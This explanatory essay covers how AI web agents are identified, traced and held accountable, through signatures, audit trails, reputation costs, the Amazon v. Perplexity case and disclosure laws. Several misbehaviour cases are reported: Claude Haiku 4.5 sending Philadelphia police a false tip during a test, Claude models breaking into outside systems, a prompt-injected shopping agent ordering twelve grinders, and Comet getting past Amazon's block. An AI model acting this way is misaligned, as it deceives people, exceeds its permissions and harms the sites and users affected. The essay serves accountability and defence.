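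These services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or about two cents a page. An AI company whose bot is banned from a site can still use them to get the page without sending a bot under its own name.

### How far the comparison applies to signatures

Signed requests have the same weakness as robots.txt because the operator decides whether to declare its agent. The shop can write a rule for Example AI's signature, but the rule won't affect an agent that Example AI sends unsigned and identifies as Chrome. Perplexity couldn't have answered Cloudflare's accusation by signing its declared traffic either, because it could still have sent other requests unsigned.

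Some rules would also remain requests, because a signature can show who took a page but not what they did with it. For example, Cloudflare is adding a `use` field to robots.txt that lets a site state whether a bot must store nothing, may index and quote a page with a link back, or may reproduce it in full. Cloudflare says that bots it catches abusing the field will lose their verified status. This is a serious threat to a well-known operator because more than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare, but it does not deter a scraper that never had the status.

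Robots.txt relies on the bot's software to enforce access rules, while signatures let the shop's server enforce them. The server can refuse every request that carries Example AI's valid signature, whatever Example AI's policy on user-requested fetches. It can also reject an impostor who uses Example AI's name without its key, whereas robots.txt gives an impostor the same permissions as the real bot.

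Signatures would also make violations easier to prove. When a log shows ChatGPT-User on a disallowed page, OpenAI can reply that a spoofer may have sent the request. Unless someone had stolen its key, OpenAI would find it much harder to disown a request with a fresh signature that covered the page's path. An operator that intends to ignore a site's rules therefore has a good reason not to sign its requests, and the protocol can't force it to sign them.

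## Tracing an agent's action to a responsible party

A site can use a declaration to block an agent, but blocking doesn't recover a loss the agent has already caused. To recover it, the site needs someone to hold accountable, which means finding out who is responsible, showing what happened, and imposing a consequence such as a refund, a ban or a lawsuit. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Her examples include an agent that exceeds its user's travel budget and one that buys something its user told it not to buy.

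### From a log entry to a person

Suppose an agent using Example AI's signature orders a grinder for $148 on 27 November, and the shop ships it. In December the card's owner tells her bank that she never ordered it, and the bank takes the money back. To trace the order to a person, the shop has to start from one entry in its log and follow five links.

| Link | Record needed | Who holds it | What can break the link |
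|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry to declared URL | The signed headers and the public key that checks them | The shop or its CDN | An unsigned request, or a log that kept only the word "verified" |
| URL to domain holder | The registration record for the day of the order | The domain registrar | False details, or a domain that has changed hands |
| Domain holder to operator | A contract or hosting record | The domain holder | A platform that signs for all its customers with one key |
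| Operator to customer account | The session that sent the order | The operator | Deleted logs, or nothing in the request to pick out one session |
| Customer account to user | Sign-up, payment and login records | The operator and its payment provider | A false name, or a shared or stolen account |

The shop controls only the first record, and can easily lose it. Operators remove old keys from their directories when they replace them, so to prove in March what Example AI signed in November, the shop needs to have saved the public key in November. It also needs to have saved the signed headers, because Example AI could dismiss a log line reading "verified: Example AI" as the shop's invention, but the shop could not have produced the signature without Example AI's private key. The signature must also cover the order, not just the site's name.

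For the second and third links, the shop depends on companies that have no obligation to it. Registrars often keep a domain holder's name out of the public record, so the shop may need a court order to get it. If the agent ran in a rented browser, the domain may lead only to the browser company, and the shop would need that company's records to identify the customer who was using the browser.

Example AI can easily find the right session if the shop quotes an order number. A complaint about page views is harder to trace because dozens of customers' agents may have viewed the same page in the same minute. The trace ends at an account holder, who may not be the culprit. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, advises them to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed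 the action.

A chain of five links fails more often than any single link. If each link worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the shop would reach the right person only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The shop doesn't always have to trace an order to the user. If Example AI refunds any order that its agent placed without permission, the shop can claim the money from Example AI, which has the account records and can pursue the user itself. For a $148 loss, this is probably the only practical remedy, since a court order would cost more than the grinder.

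### An identifier for each running agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024) propose strengthening the link between the operator and the account by giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier that anyone dealing with the instance could use to look up information about it. They compare it to an aircraft identifier, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. After an incident, an investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to investigate, and anyone facing a malfunctioning system could find out whom to ask to shut it down.

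In the grinder case, the order might include the instance identifier `run-7731`. The shop would give it to Example AI, which could find the session with one search even if thousands of its agents had been shopping at the time. The shop would not need the user's name. Flanagan reports that engineers are now discussing the same distinction between a piece of software and one running copy of it for OAuth, the protocol behind many login and permission systems. OAuth client identifiers have not always separated the two.

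An operator's URL is the same for every session, so it can't identify the session behind an action. An instance identifier can, but only if the operator's records are reliable. Example AI could delete the session or give two sessions the same identifier. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer is the operator, and can make up an identifier or leave it out. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

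A second paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025), describes a broader set of systems outside the agent that would attribute its actions, shape its dealings with others, and detect and remedy harm. "Identity binding" would tie an agent or its actions to a legal identity. A shop needs that link before it can sue. Incident reporting would help people learn what happened, and rollbacks would undo an agent's actions. A rollback could cancel the grinder order before the parcel leaves the warehouse, but not after someone has collected the parcel and disappeared. Both papers propose frameworks for others to build and test, so they offer little evidence of how often such tracing would succeed.

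### Matching records across several companies

Tracing becomes harder when one agent passes work to another, because no company's logs show the whole sequence. In May 2026, Kühlewind and colleagues from Fraunhofer SIT and Microsoft asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on this problem. According to their request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), companies have no common way to connect the partial records in existing logs and permission systems and establish who initiated an action and under what authority.

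Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, set out the technical design. It has four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | In the grinder purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What the user asked for or approved | The user's request for a grinder under $150 |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another | The permission that Example AI's agent passes to a checkout agent |
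| Authorisation transition | A change in what the agent may do | The user raising her limit to $160 to cover delivery |
| Action | What took effect at a tool or service | The order that the shop received |

Each party records its own part, and a shared trace identifier travels with the requests so that an auditor can put the records together later. The shop's record of the order might look like this. The field names follow the draft's examples, which are placeholders:

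```json
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-8841",
  "parent_id": "int-302",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-27T15:04:10Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "example-ai-shopping-agent"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "user-5512"},
  "action": {"type": "api_call", "target": "shop.test",
             "operation": "place_order"},
  "delegation_chain": ["user-5512", "example-ai-shopping-agent"]
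}
```

The `parent_id` points to the record of the user's request. An auditor who doubts the order can look up that request, then replay the authorisation records to see what limit applied at 15:04.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she has to know which of the three agents was at fault. Suppose the delegation record from her agent to the agency's specifies "economy, up to $300", but the record from the agency's agent to the airline's gives no class or price. Then the agency's agent dropped the limit. If the first record had no limit either, the fault would lie with the user's agent.

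This works only if the records are accurate. Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent is untrustworthy, so they want services to record requests as they received them, not as the agent reported them, and they want an auditing service that is independent of the agent. For more assurance, a record can include evidence of what software was running at the time, and the auditing service can enter the record in an append-only transparency log. To keep a conversation private, the log can store only a hash of the transcript. If Example AI later produced an altered transcript, its hash would not match the one in the log.

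The draft acknowledges that the architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who collude across all the roles. Example AI could also enter a false transcript in the log from the start. The shop's and the user's records might contradict it, but only if they cover the same events.

The proposal drew objections from the beginning. In the IETF mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing working groups. Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie, an API key or a homemade session token instead of OAuth. Such chains are common. An agent that works in the user's own browser typically uses her login cookie, which doesn't record that she delegated anything.

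The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July. The two authors published a revised architecture in September, and the session did take place in November, at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan, who attended the meeting, describes the challenge of identifying agents as a recurring theme there. There seems to be no public report yet of whether the session led to a working group. The September architecture is the two authors' own draft, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

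### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A case from July 2026 shows how little of this chain may be available in practice. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases, and submitted a false tip.

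Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). These instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The tip it sent to the police read like a message from a possible witness. Referring to the street named on the page, the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

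Anthropic, not the police, discovered the tip. It told the department on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. The police then searched the site's tip records, found the message marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Two days later Anthropic published its account. Press reports give no date for Anthropic's discovery, so it is unclear how much of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company knew.

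It is also unclear whether the agent declared itself to the site. Fortune's report gives no User-Agent string, network address or signature for the request, and no other published account seems to either. The message, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, does not mention AI.

Investigators usually have to work from the site's log to the operator. In this case, the information went from the operator's records to the site. The later steps in the trace were unusually short because Anthropic ran the agent for its own test, so there was no outside customer to find. But the police had no reason to start a search, because the tip looked like ordinary spam.

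A signed request would therefore have helped only if someone had acted on it. The police site could have refused signed agents at the tip form or put their submissions in a separate queue. It could also have sent an automatic receipt to the operator's published contact address, which might have alerted Anthropic in July. Without such measures, a signature from Anthropic in the log would probably have gone unnoticed, as the tip did.

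Finding such actions can be difficult even for the operator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for a different set of incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that it contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial filter, and found no further incidents of similar severity. An outside investigator would have needed access to Anthropic's records to carry out any of these searches.

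*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that, after the false tip, Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable" and their officials met representatives of the company. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and said it was changing its training. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires companies to disclose such incidents. Fortune mentions no fine or lawsuit.

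All of this happened because Anthropic chose to come forward. A company that had found the tip and said nothing would probably have faced no consequences, because the police had no other sign that an AI agent was involved. Outsiders also cannot verify much of the wider account. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and does not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

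### A hijacked agent with a valid signature

An agent can also cause harm because an outsider has taken control of it. Suppose the user asks Example AI's agent to compare grinders. One review page contains hidden instructions for any AI agent to order twelve grinders and send them to a certain address. The agent follows them, and the shop receives an order for $1,776 (twelve at $148 each, including delivery) with a fresh signature from Example AI covering the whole order.

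The shop can trace the order to Example AI and, with its help, to the user. Neither of them wanted it. The person who wrote the hidden text does not appear in the chain, because he never sent the shop anything. Several other events would leave the same entry in the shop's log:

| What happened | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The user asked for twelve grinders | Her instruction to the agent |
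| The model misread a request for one | A transcript showing that request and no hostile text |
| A web page hijacked the agent | A transcript that includes the text of the page |
| A thief took over the user's account | Login records showing an unfamiliar device |
| A thief stole Example AI's signing key | A complete session log that contains no such order |

Example AI holds nearly all these records and has a stake in who is held responsible. It may have to pay if its model misread the request, but perhaps not if the user let someone steal her password. Entering hashes of the records in an outside log when the agent acts would make it harder for the company to revise them after a complaint. The user can also keep her own copy of what she asked for.

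To find the attacker, an investigator would have to start again from the review page. The website may have a record of the account that posted the text, and the delivery address may also lead to someone, but each trail can fail in its own ways. The transcript is essential because without its copy of the page, the investigator might not know that an attack had taken place.

Loosemore notes that the service has to enforce the limits itself, because a hijacked agent will not stay within its permission. If the shop required a delegation token, and the user's token permitted one order of up to $150, the shop would refuse the order for twelve grinders. The attacker could still order one grinder, unless the token also fixed the delivery address. The limit would reduce the largest possible loss from $1,776 to $150. Loosemore also recommends asking the person to confirm anything unusual, sending a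 receipt, and providing a way to undo the action. The receipt especially helps against hijacking, because the user is the person most likely to notice an order she didn't place.

If the shop responds by restricting Example AI's name, it will slow down all of Example AI's honest customers. That gives Example AI a reason to improve its defences, but the attacker loses nothing, because he was using someone else's name.

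### When a new name costs $12

Reputation is an easier way for a shop to hold an agent's operator accountable than a lawsuit, because the shop needs only a URL and a record of how agents using that URL have behaved, not the operator's legal name. But an operator can escape a bad record by registering another domain and generating new keys.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem using game theory in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, many players meet repeatedly in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Players sometimes make mistakes, eventually leave, and can change their names whenever they like. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can produce significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. If newcomers enjoyed full trust, a cheat could regain it by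 changing his name.

For an agent's operator, the condition is roughly this: reputation deters abuse only if

gain from abuse < value of the standing lost + cost of a new name.

Suppose an operator's agent earns $2,000 a month in commissions from shops. The operator could make $3,000 in one day by using the agent to test stolen card numbers at the shops' checkouts, but the shops would then block the agent's name. A new name would cost $100, which covers $12 for a domain and $88 of setup work.

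| Treatment of new names | Lost with the old name | Cost of a new name | Profit from abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as established names | $0 | $100 | $2,900 |
| Half the usual earnings for two months | $2,000 | $100 | $900 |
| Half the usual earnings for three months | $3,000 | $100 | −$100 |
| Same as established names, with a $3,000 deposit | $3,000 | $100 | −$100 |

In the first row, the operator can repeat the abuse every day. Three months of reduced earnings are enough to deter the abuse, but every honest newcomer also loses $3,000, which is the "social cost" in Friedman and Resnick's title.

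The figures in the table apply only if shops always notice the abuse and attribute it to the right name. If they do so only half the time, the operator's expected loss halves, so the loss when caught would have to exceed $6,000, or about six months of reduced earnings. When logs are unreliable or signatures are missing, shops therefore have to distrust newcomers, including honest ones, for longer to get the same deterrent.

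Shops that distrust newcomers should also avoid judging a name by its age. An operator could register 100 domains for $1,200, leave them unused for three months, and then have 100 names old enough to pass an age check. Shops should instead judge a name by its record of completed, undisputed orders. An operator could fake some of these orders by buying from itself or from a friendly shop, but that costs more than waiting.

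Low limits for newcomers can work better than poor service, because they also reduce the operator's gain. If the $3,000 comes from testing 6,000 cards in a day, each test is worth 50 cents. If a shop limits a new name to 100 checkout attempts a day, the operator makes only $50 a day, which is less than the new name costs. Few honest start-ups would place more than 100 orders a day at one shop, so the limit would hardly affect them. But the operator could visit ten shops with separate limits and make $500. The limit would have to cover all ten shops together, which a CDN or card network could arrange more easily than the shops could.

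A deposit lets shops trust newcomers at once. An honest operator eventually gets its $3,000 back, and at 5% interest the deposit costs it $150 a year. That is far less than the $3,000 it would lose under the three-month rule, though a hobbyist might not have $3,000 to deposit. Friedman and Resnick raise a similar objection to entry fees, which exclude people who have little to gain from taking part. Someone also has to hold the money and decide when an operator forfeits it. Claims would need evidence, such as a signature covering the disputed order, because otherwise a dishonest shop could claim the deposits of honest operators. A hijacked agent would produce that evidence too, so its operator could lose the deposit because of a stranger's attack.

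An operator with a verified legal identity can still be sued or prosecuted after it abandons its name. Suppose a new company, domain and keys cost $600, and new names get the same treatment as old ones. The operator would still make $2,400 from the abuse if its name were all it could lose. A one-in-five chance of paying $15,000 in damages would add an expected cost of $3,000 and make the abuse unprofitable. That chance may be much lower when each shop has lost only a few hundred dollars, or when the company has no assets and its director lives abroad.

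Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to prevent name changes without revealing who is behind a name. A trusted issuer would give each person one free pseudonym for a particular setting and refuse to issue a second. It would use a blind signature, which lets the issuer sign the pseudonym without seeing it, so even the issuer couldn't connect the name to the person. This suits individuals better than companies, because a person has only one legal identity to present, while an operator can set up another company and ask for another name.

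## Whether agents should have to identify themselves

An operator can register a new domain for $12, or send out unidentified agents for free. Signatures, cards and deposits affect only the operators that take part, so some website owners want contracts or laws to require agents to identify themselves. Opponents answer that an agent is its user's tool, like a browser, and that a site has no right to choose which tools its visitors use.

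### The case for a duty

Amazon has pushed hardest for agents to identify themselves, in a dispute with Perplexity over its Comet browser. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on a site while the user is logged in. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that Comet must stop presenting itself as Google Chrome, identify its agent, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. Amazon's Conditions of Use already required agents to identify themselves.

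Kaba gives several reasons. A store can monitor agents and restrict harmful ones only if it can tell which visitors are agents. An attacker can hijack an agent and steal a customer's data. The Assistant may miss the best price or delivery method, and it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery that is already on its way. Amazon also had to spend money tracing Comet's activity and developing ways to block it. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

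Declarations can also help a shop trace a loss to a responsible party. A declaration doesn't stop a hijacking, but it would let Amazon ask for an extra confirmation when an agent places an order. The complaint about a worse shopping experience is a weaker reason, since users choose the Assistant and can stop using it. A duty to identify agents would bind mainly honest operators, because thieves testing stolen cards would ignore it. It would still be useful, since a few large companies send most of the agent traffic that sites can recognise.

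### The case against a duty

In a statement quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, Perplexity says its assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only for its user. On this view, once Amazon allows a customer to shop on its site, she can decide whether to do so through an assistant.

Browser engineers have long called a browser a "user agent" because it works for the person using it and not for the site. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, points out that other browsers besides Comet use Chrome's name. Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's User-Agent string, and Brave does something similar much of the time, because many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. If a site's terms could force an agent to declare itself, they could also force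 a browser to declare its ad blocker, and the site could then refuse that browser.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a related argument to the appeals court with Mozilla and three other organisations. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) warns that Amazon's position would let sites forbid password managers and screen readers. It also describes research that relied on automated visits. ProPublica's journalists used software that simulated an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Another team used browser automation to send inquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Neither study would have worked well if its bot had declared itself, because Amazon or the hosts could have behaved differently if they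 had known about the test.

Requiring agents to identify themselves also raises concerns about competition. Amazon has its own shopping agent, Rufus, which covers only products sold on Amazon. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. An agent can skip the sponsored results at the top of a search page, so Amazon has a commercial reason to recognise agents, whatever its security concerns.

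The comparison with a browser explains who decided to visit the shop better than it explains who decided on each click. A screen reader doesn't decide which grinder to buy, whereas the Assistant's choices come from a model on Perplexity's servers. Educated Guesswork concedes that nothing technical would stop a vendor from sending the browser instructions unrelated to the user's request.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after an agent identifies itself. Amazon asks agents to identify themselves and to leave if told to. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block its Assistant. Sites already often refuse agents that identify themselves honestly, so operators have little reason to treat the two demands separately.

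### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute began before Comet. In November 2024, according to Kaba, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store and blocked it, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025.

Amazon alleged in its complaint that Perplexity's agent "covertly poses as a human customer". It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. To win under the CFAA provision on which it sought an injunction, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

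On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" for Amazon and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's password-protected accounts and required the company to destroy the data the agents had collected. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook members' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

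On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it.
2. Perplexity's servers never enter Amazon's. The browser on the user's own machine requests each page. The Assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to go next.
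3. The Assistant can't be the one accessing Amazon either, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in the words of the opinion that McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes.
4. That leaves the user, who accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.
5. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts must resolve any ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

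The California claim failed for the same reason. That state's law defines access more broadly, but a claim under it still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be acting alone, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, and the agent would work without that connection. Amazon would probably object to that version just as much.

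### What the ruling leaves open about disguise

The court didn't decide whether an agent may present itself as Chrome. Once it had decided that Perplexity was not the one accessing Amazon, it didn't need to consider whether the name was deceptive.

| Question | Position after 4 August |
|---|---|
| Did Perplexity access Amazon's computers? | Probably not, given how Comet works |
| Did Amazon's objections make the access unauthorised? | Not decided |
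| Was using Chrome's name deceptive? | Not decided |
| Did hiding the agent amount to computer fraud? | Not decided, because Amazon sought the injunction under another part of the CFAA |
| Can Amazon ban undeclared agents in its terms of service? | The ruling does not impair its ability to regulate users' access this way |
| Could Perplexity be liable for the agent's actions in tort? | Expressly left open |
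| Would an agent under closer control by its developer be treated the same way? | Expressly left open |

The claim in the fourth row deals most directly with identity. Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity, with intent to defraud, hid the agent's activity and sent requests that falsely appeared to come from logged-in customers. HaystackID, which sells services for handling evidence in lawsuits, reports that Amazon did not press this claim on appeal.

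The court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, at an early stage and on limited evidence. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) reports that the court did not consider whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss. On harm, the judges thought users would blame the Assistant, not Amazon, for a poor shopping experience, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

Contract law may serve sites better, as the earlier case *hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, a data company, on the CFAA, but the trial court later found that hiQ's scraping and fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* likewise treats a failure to identify an agent as a contract dispute. Wilson Sonsini's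 *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists other possible claims, including interference with property and with business relationships. Even EFF, which welcomed the decision, accepts that Amazon may have other viable claims.

The problem with a contract claim is that if the user is the one accessing the shop, she may also be the one breaking its terms. A shop is unlikely to sue a customer over a coffee grinder, but it could close her account, even if she never knew what name her browser was sending.

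The ruling also affects how companies build agents. Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their tools visit. An agent that runs on the user's computer avoids such connections, while one that runs in its operator's data centre may carry more legal risk. The ruling therefore gives operators a reason to run agents on users' computers, where shops find them harder to recognise.

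Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. It then returned to the trial court with an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported on 21 September that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This is an allegation, but the August ruling rested on how Comet's parts communicate, so new evidence on that point could change the outcome. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, which it could do without a court's permission because it had a way to recognise Muse.

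### What disclosure laws require

Laws in the European Union and California require some AI systems or bots to disclose what they are. Neither law was written to make software identify itself to web servers.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with natural persons (human beings) so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act, passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date the article starts to apply. If Example AI's agent chats with an employee of the grinder shop about a late parcel, the employee should learn that she is talking to an AI system. If the agent only loads pages and submits an order form, no person is on the other end, so the duty doesn't seem to apply. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, but not on web requests.

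California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, but only where the aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law counts companies as persons, so a shop could in principle be the one deceived. But an agent that identifies itself as Chrome and places an honest order at the listed price has not obviously deceived the shop about the content of a message. The law also defines a bot as an automated account in which a person performs almost none of the actions, which fits poorly with an agent that shares its user's account.

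The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has treated this as a technical problem. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on how organisations could use existing standards, such as OAuth, to identify agents, limit what they may do and record their actions. The paper proposes a project to produce practical guidance and doesn't require agents to identify themselves to websites.

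None of these texts gives the grinder shop a right to know that a visitor is an agent. If the shop wants that right, it has to write the requirement into its own terms of use.

### Tracking and gatekeeping

A general duty to identify agents could expose their users. If services could link an agent's activities to each other and to its user, they could piece together what the user wanted as well as what she did. Flanagan contrasts knowing that a person visited several airline websites with knowing that she asked an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out.

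Supporters of signing can reply that a Web Bot Auth signature identifies the operator, not the user. The undated *DRAFT Charter* of the WebBotAuthN Working Group, which develops the standard, puts end-user authentication out of scope. If Example AI's five million customers all share one identifier, the identifier reveals little about any of them.

The more users share a signing key, the less it reveals about any one of them. A programmer who runs her own agent and signs with a key on her own domain shares that key with no one, so every shop she visits receives the same identifier, which is unique to her. A duty to sign would therefore reduce her privacy far more than a ChatGPT user's. Delegation tokens and trace identifiers help investigators, but they also weaken the privacy of users who share a key, because they single out one user or task.

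Flanagan suggests that services ask agents for less information. A service can often establish that an agent has the authority to do something without learning who gave it that authority. For example, a shop selling a grinder needs to know that the payment will go through and where to send the order, but it doesn't need an identifier that a pharmacy could also use.

Universal signing could also give power to the companies that check signatures. The draft charter says that the new system should not introduce any "choke points" around bot identity, and that barriers facing new bots and new sites need particular attention. Today an operator that Cloudflare declines to verify can still send unsigned requests. If signing were compulsory, Cloudflare's refusal might shut that operator out of much of the web.

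The protocol doesn't require a central register, but in practice small sites rely on their CDN's list. The group's charter excludes techniques for telling bots from other visitors and the sharing of bots' reputations. Private companies, not the group, will therefore build ways to catch agents that don't declare themselves and to decide which operators deserve trust.

### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential lets an agent prove that a trusted party has approved it without revealing which agent it is. The simplest kind is a single-use token made with a blind signature. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, supports these tokens.

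Small numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Each result is the remainder after division by 55, so 64 becomes 9. The issuer's public key is 55 and the exponent 3, and its private key is the exponent 27. Raising a number to the 27th power undoes cubing it, which only the issuer can do in a real system.

1. The agent picks a random token number, 8, and a random blinding factor, 2.
2. It hides the token by computing 8 × 2³ = 64, which becomes 9, and sends 9 to the issuer.
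3. The issuer checks that the agent's account is in good standing and has not used up its daily allowance. It then signs the 9 by raising it to the 27th power, which gives 4, and returns the 4.
4. The agent removes the blinding factor by dividing 4 by 2. The result, 2, is a valid signature on 8.
5. The agent gives the shop the token 8 and the signature 2. The shop cubes 2, gets 8 and accepts the token. It records 8 as spent so that nobody can use it again.

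The issuer has seen only 9 and 4, and the shop has seen only 8 and 2. Other tokens, with other blinding factors, would also have produced a 9, so the issuer can't tell which token it signed, even if the shop later shows it the 8. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long and hash the token before blinding it. Without the hash, anyone could pick a signature, cube it and present the result as a token.

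Tokens can support a rate limit. If the issuer gives each account 60 tokens a day and the shop requires one per page, no account can load more than 60 pages a day, and nobody learns which pages it loaded.

However, the shop can't tell whether 60 requests came from one agent or from 60, so it can't build a record of an agent's behaviour or block one that misbehaves. If an order paid for with a stolen card arrives with a token, the shop can trace the token to its issuer, but the issuer can't tell which account received it. The issuer can refuse new tokens to that account only if it learns of the abuse some other way.

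Some credentials can produce a different pseudonym for each site, so the grinder shop can recognise a returning agent but can't match its records with the pharmacy's. The shop can limit or block that pseudonym, but can't trace it to a person. The shop could also accept anonymous tokens for product pages and keep its stricter checks for the checkout, where the buyer loses little privacy because she has to give a delivery address anyway.

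Anonymous credentials don't solve the gatekeeping problem. Each shop still has to decide which issuers to accept, and if most shops accept only three, an agent that those three turn down is no better off than one that Cloudflare won't verify. A small issuer also gives little anonymity, since a token from a company with a dozen customers shows that the holder is one of those twelve.

### Caller ID as a precedent

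The United States has already made signing compulsory for caller ID. For years, callers could display almost any phone number, much as a bot can send any User-Agent string. Congress passed a law against illegal robocalls in December 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then required large phone companies to sign caller ID information on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. The signing system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after its two sets of technical rules.

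The phone company where the call starts, not the caller, signs the call and attaches one of three ratings. An A rating means the company knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number. B means it knows the customer but hasn't established a right to the number. C means only that the call entered the network through this company. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the rating to help decide whether to label or block the call.

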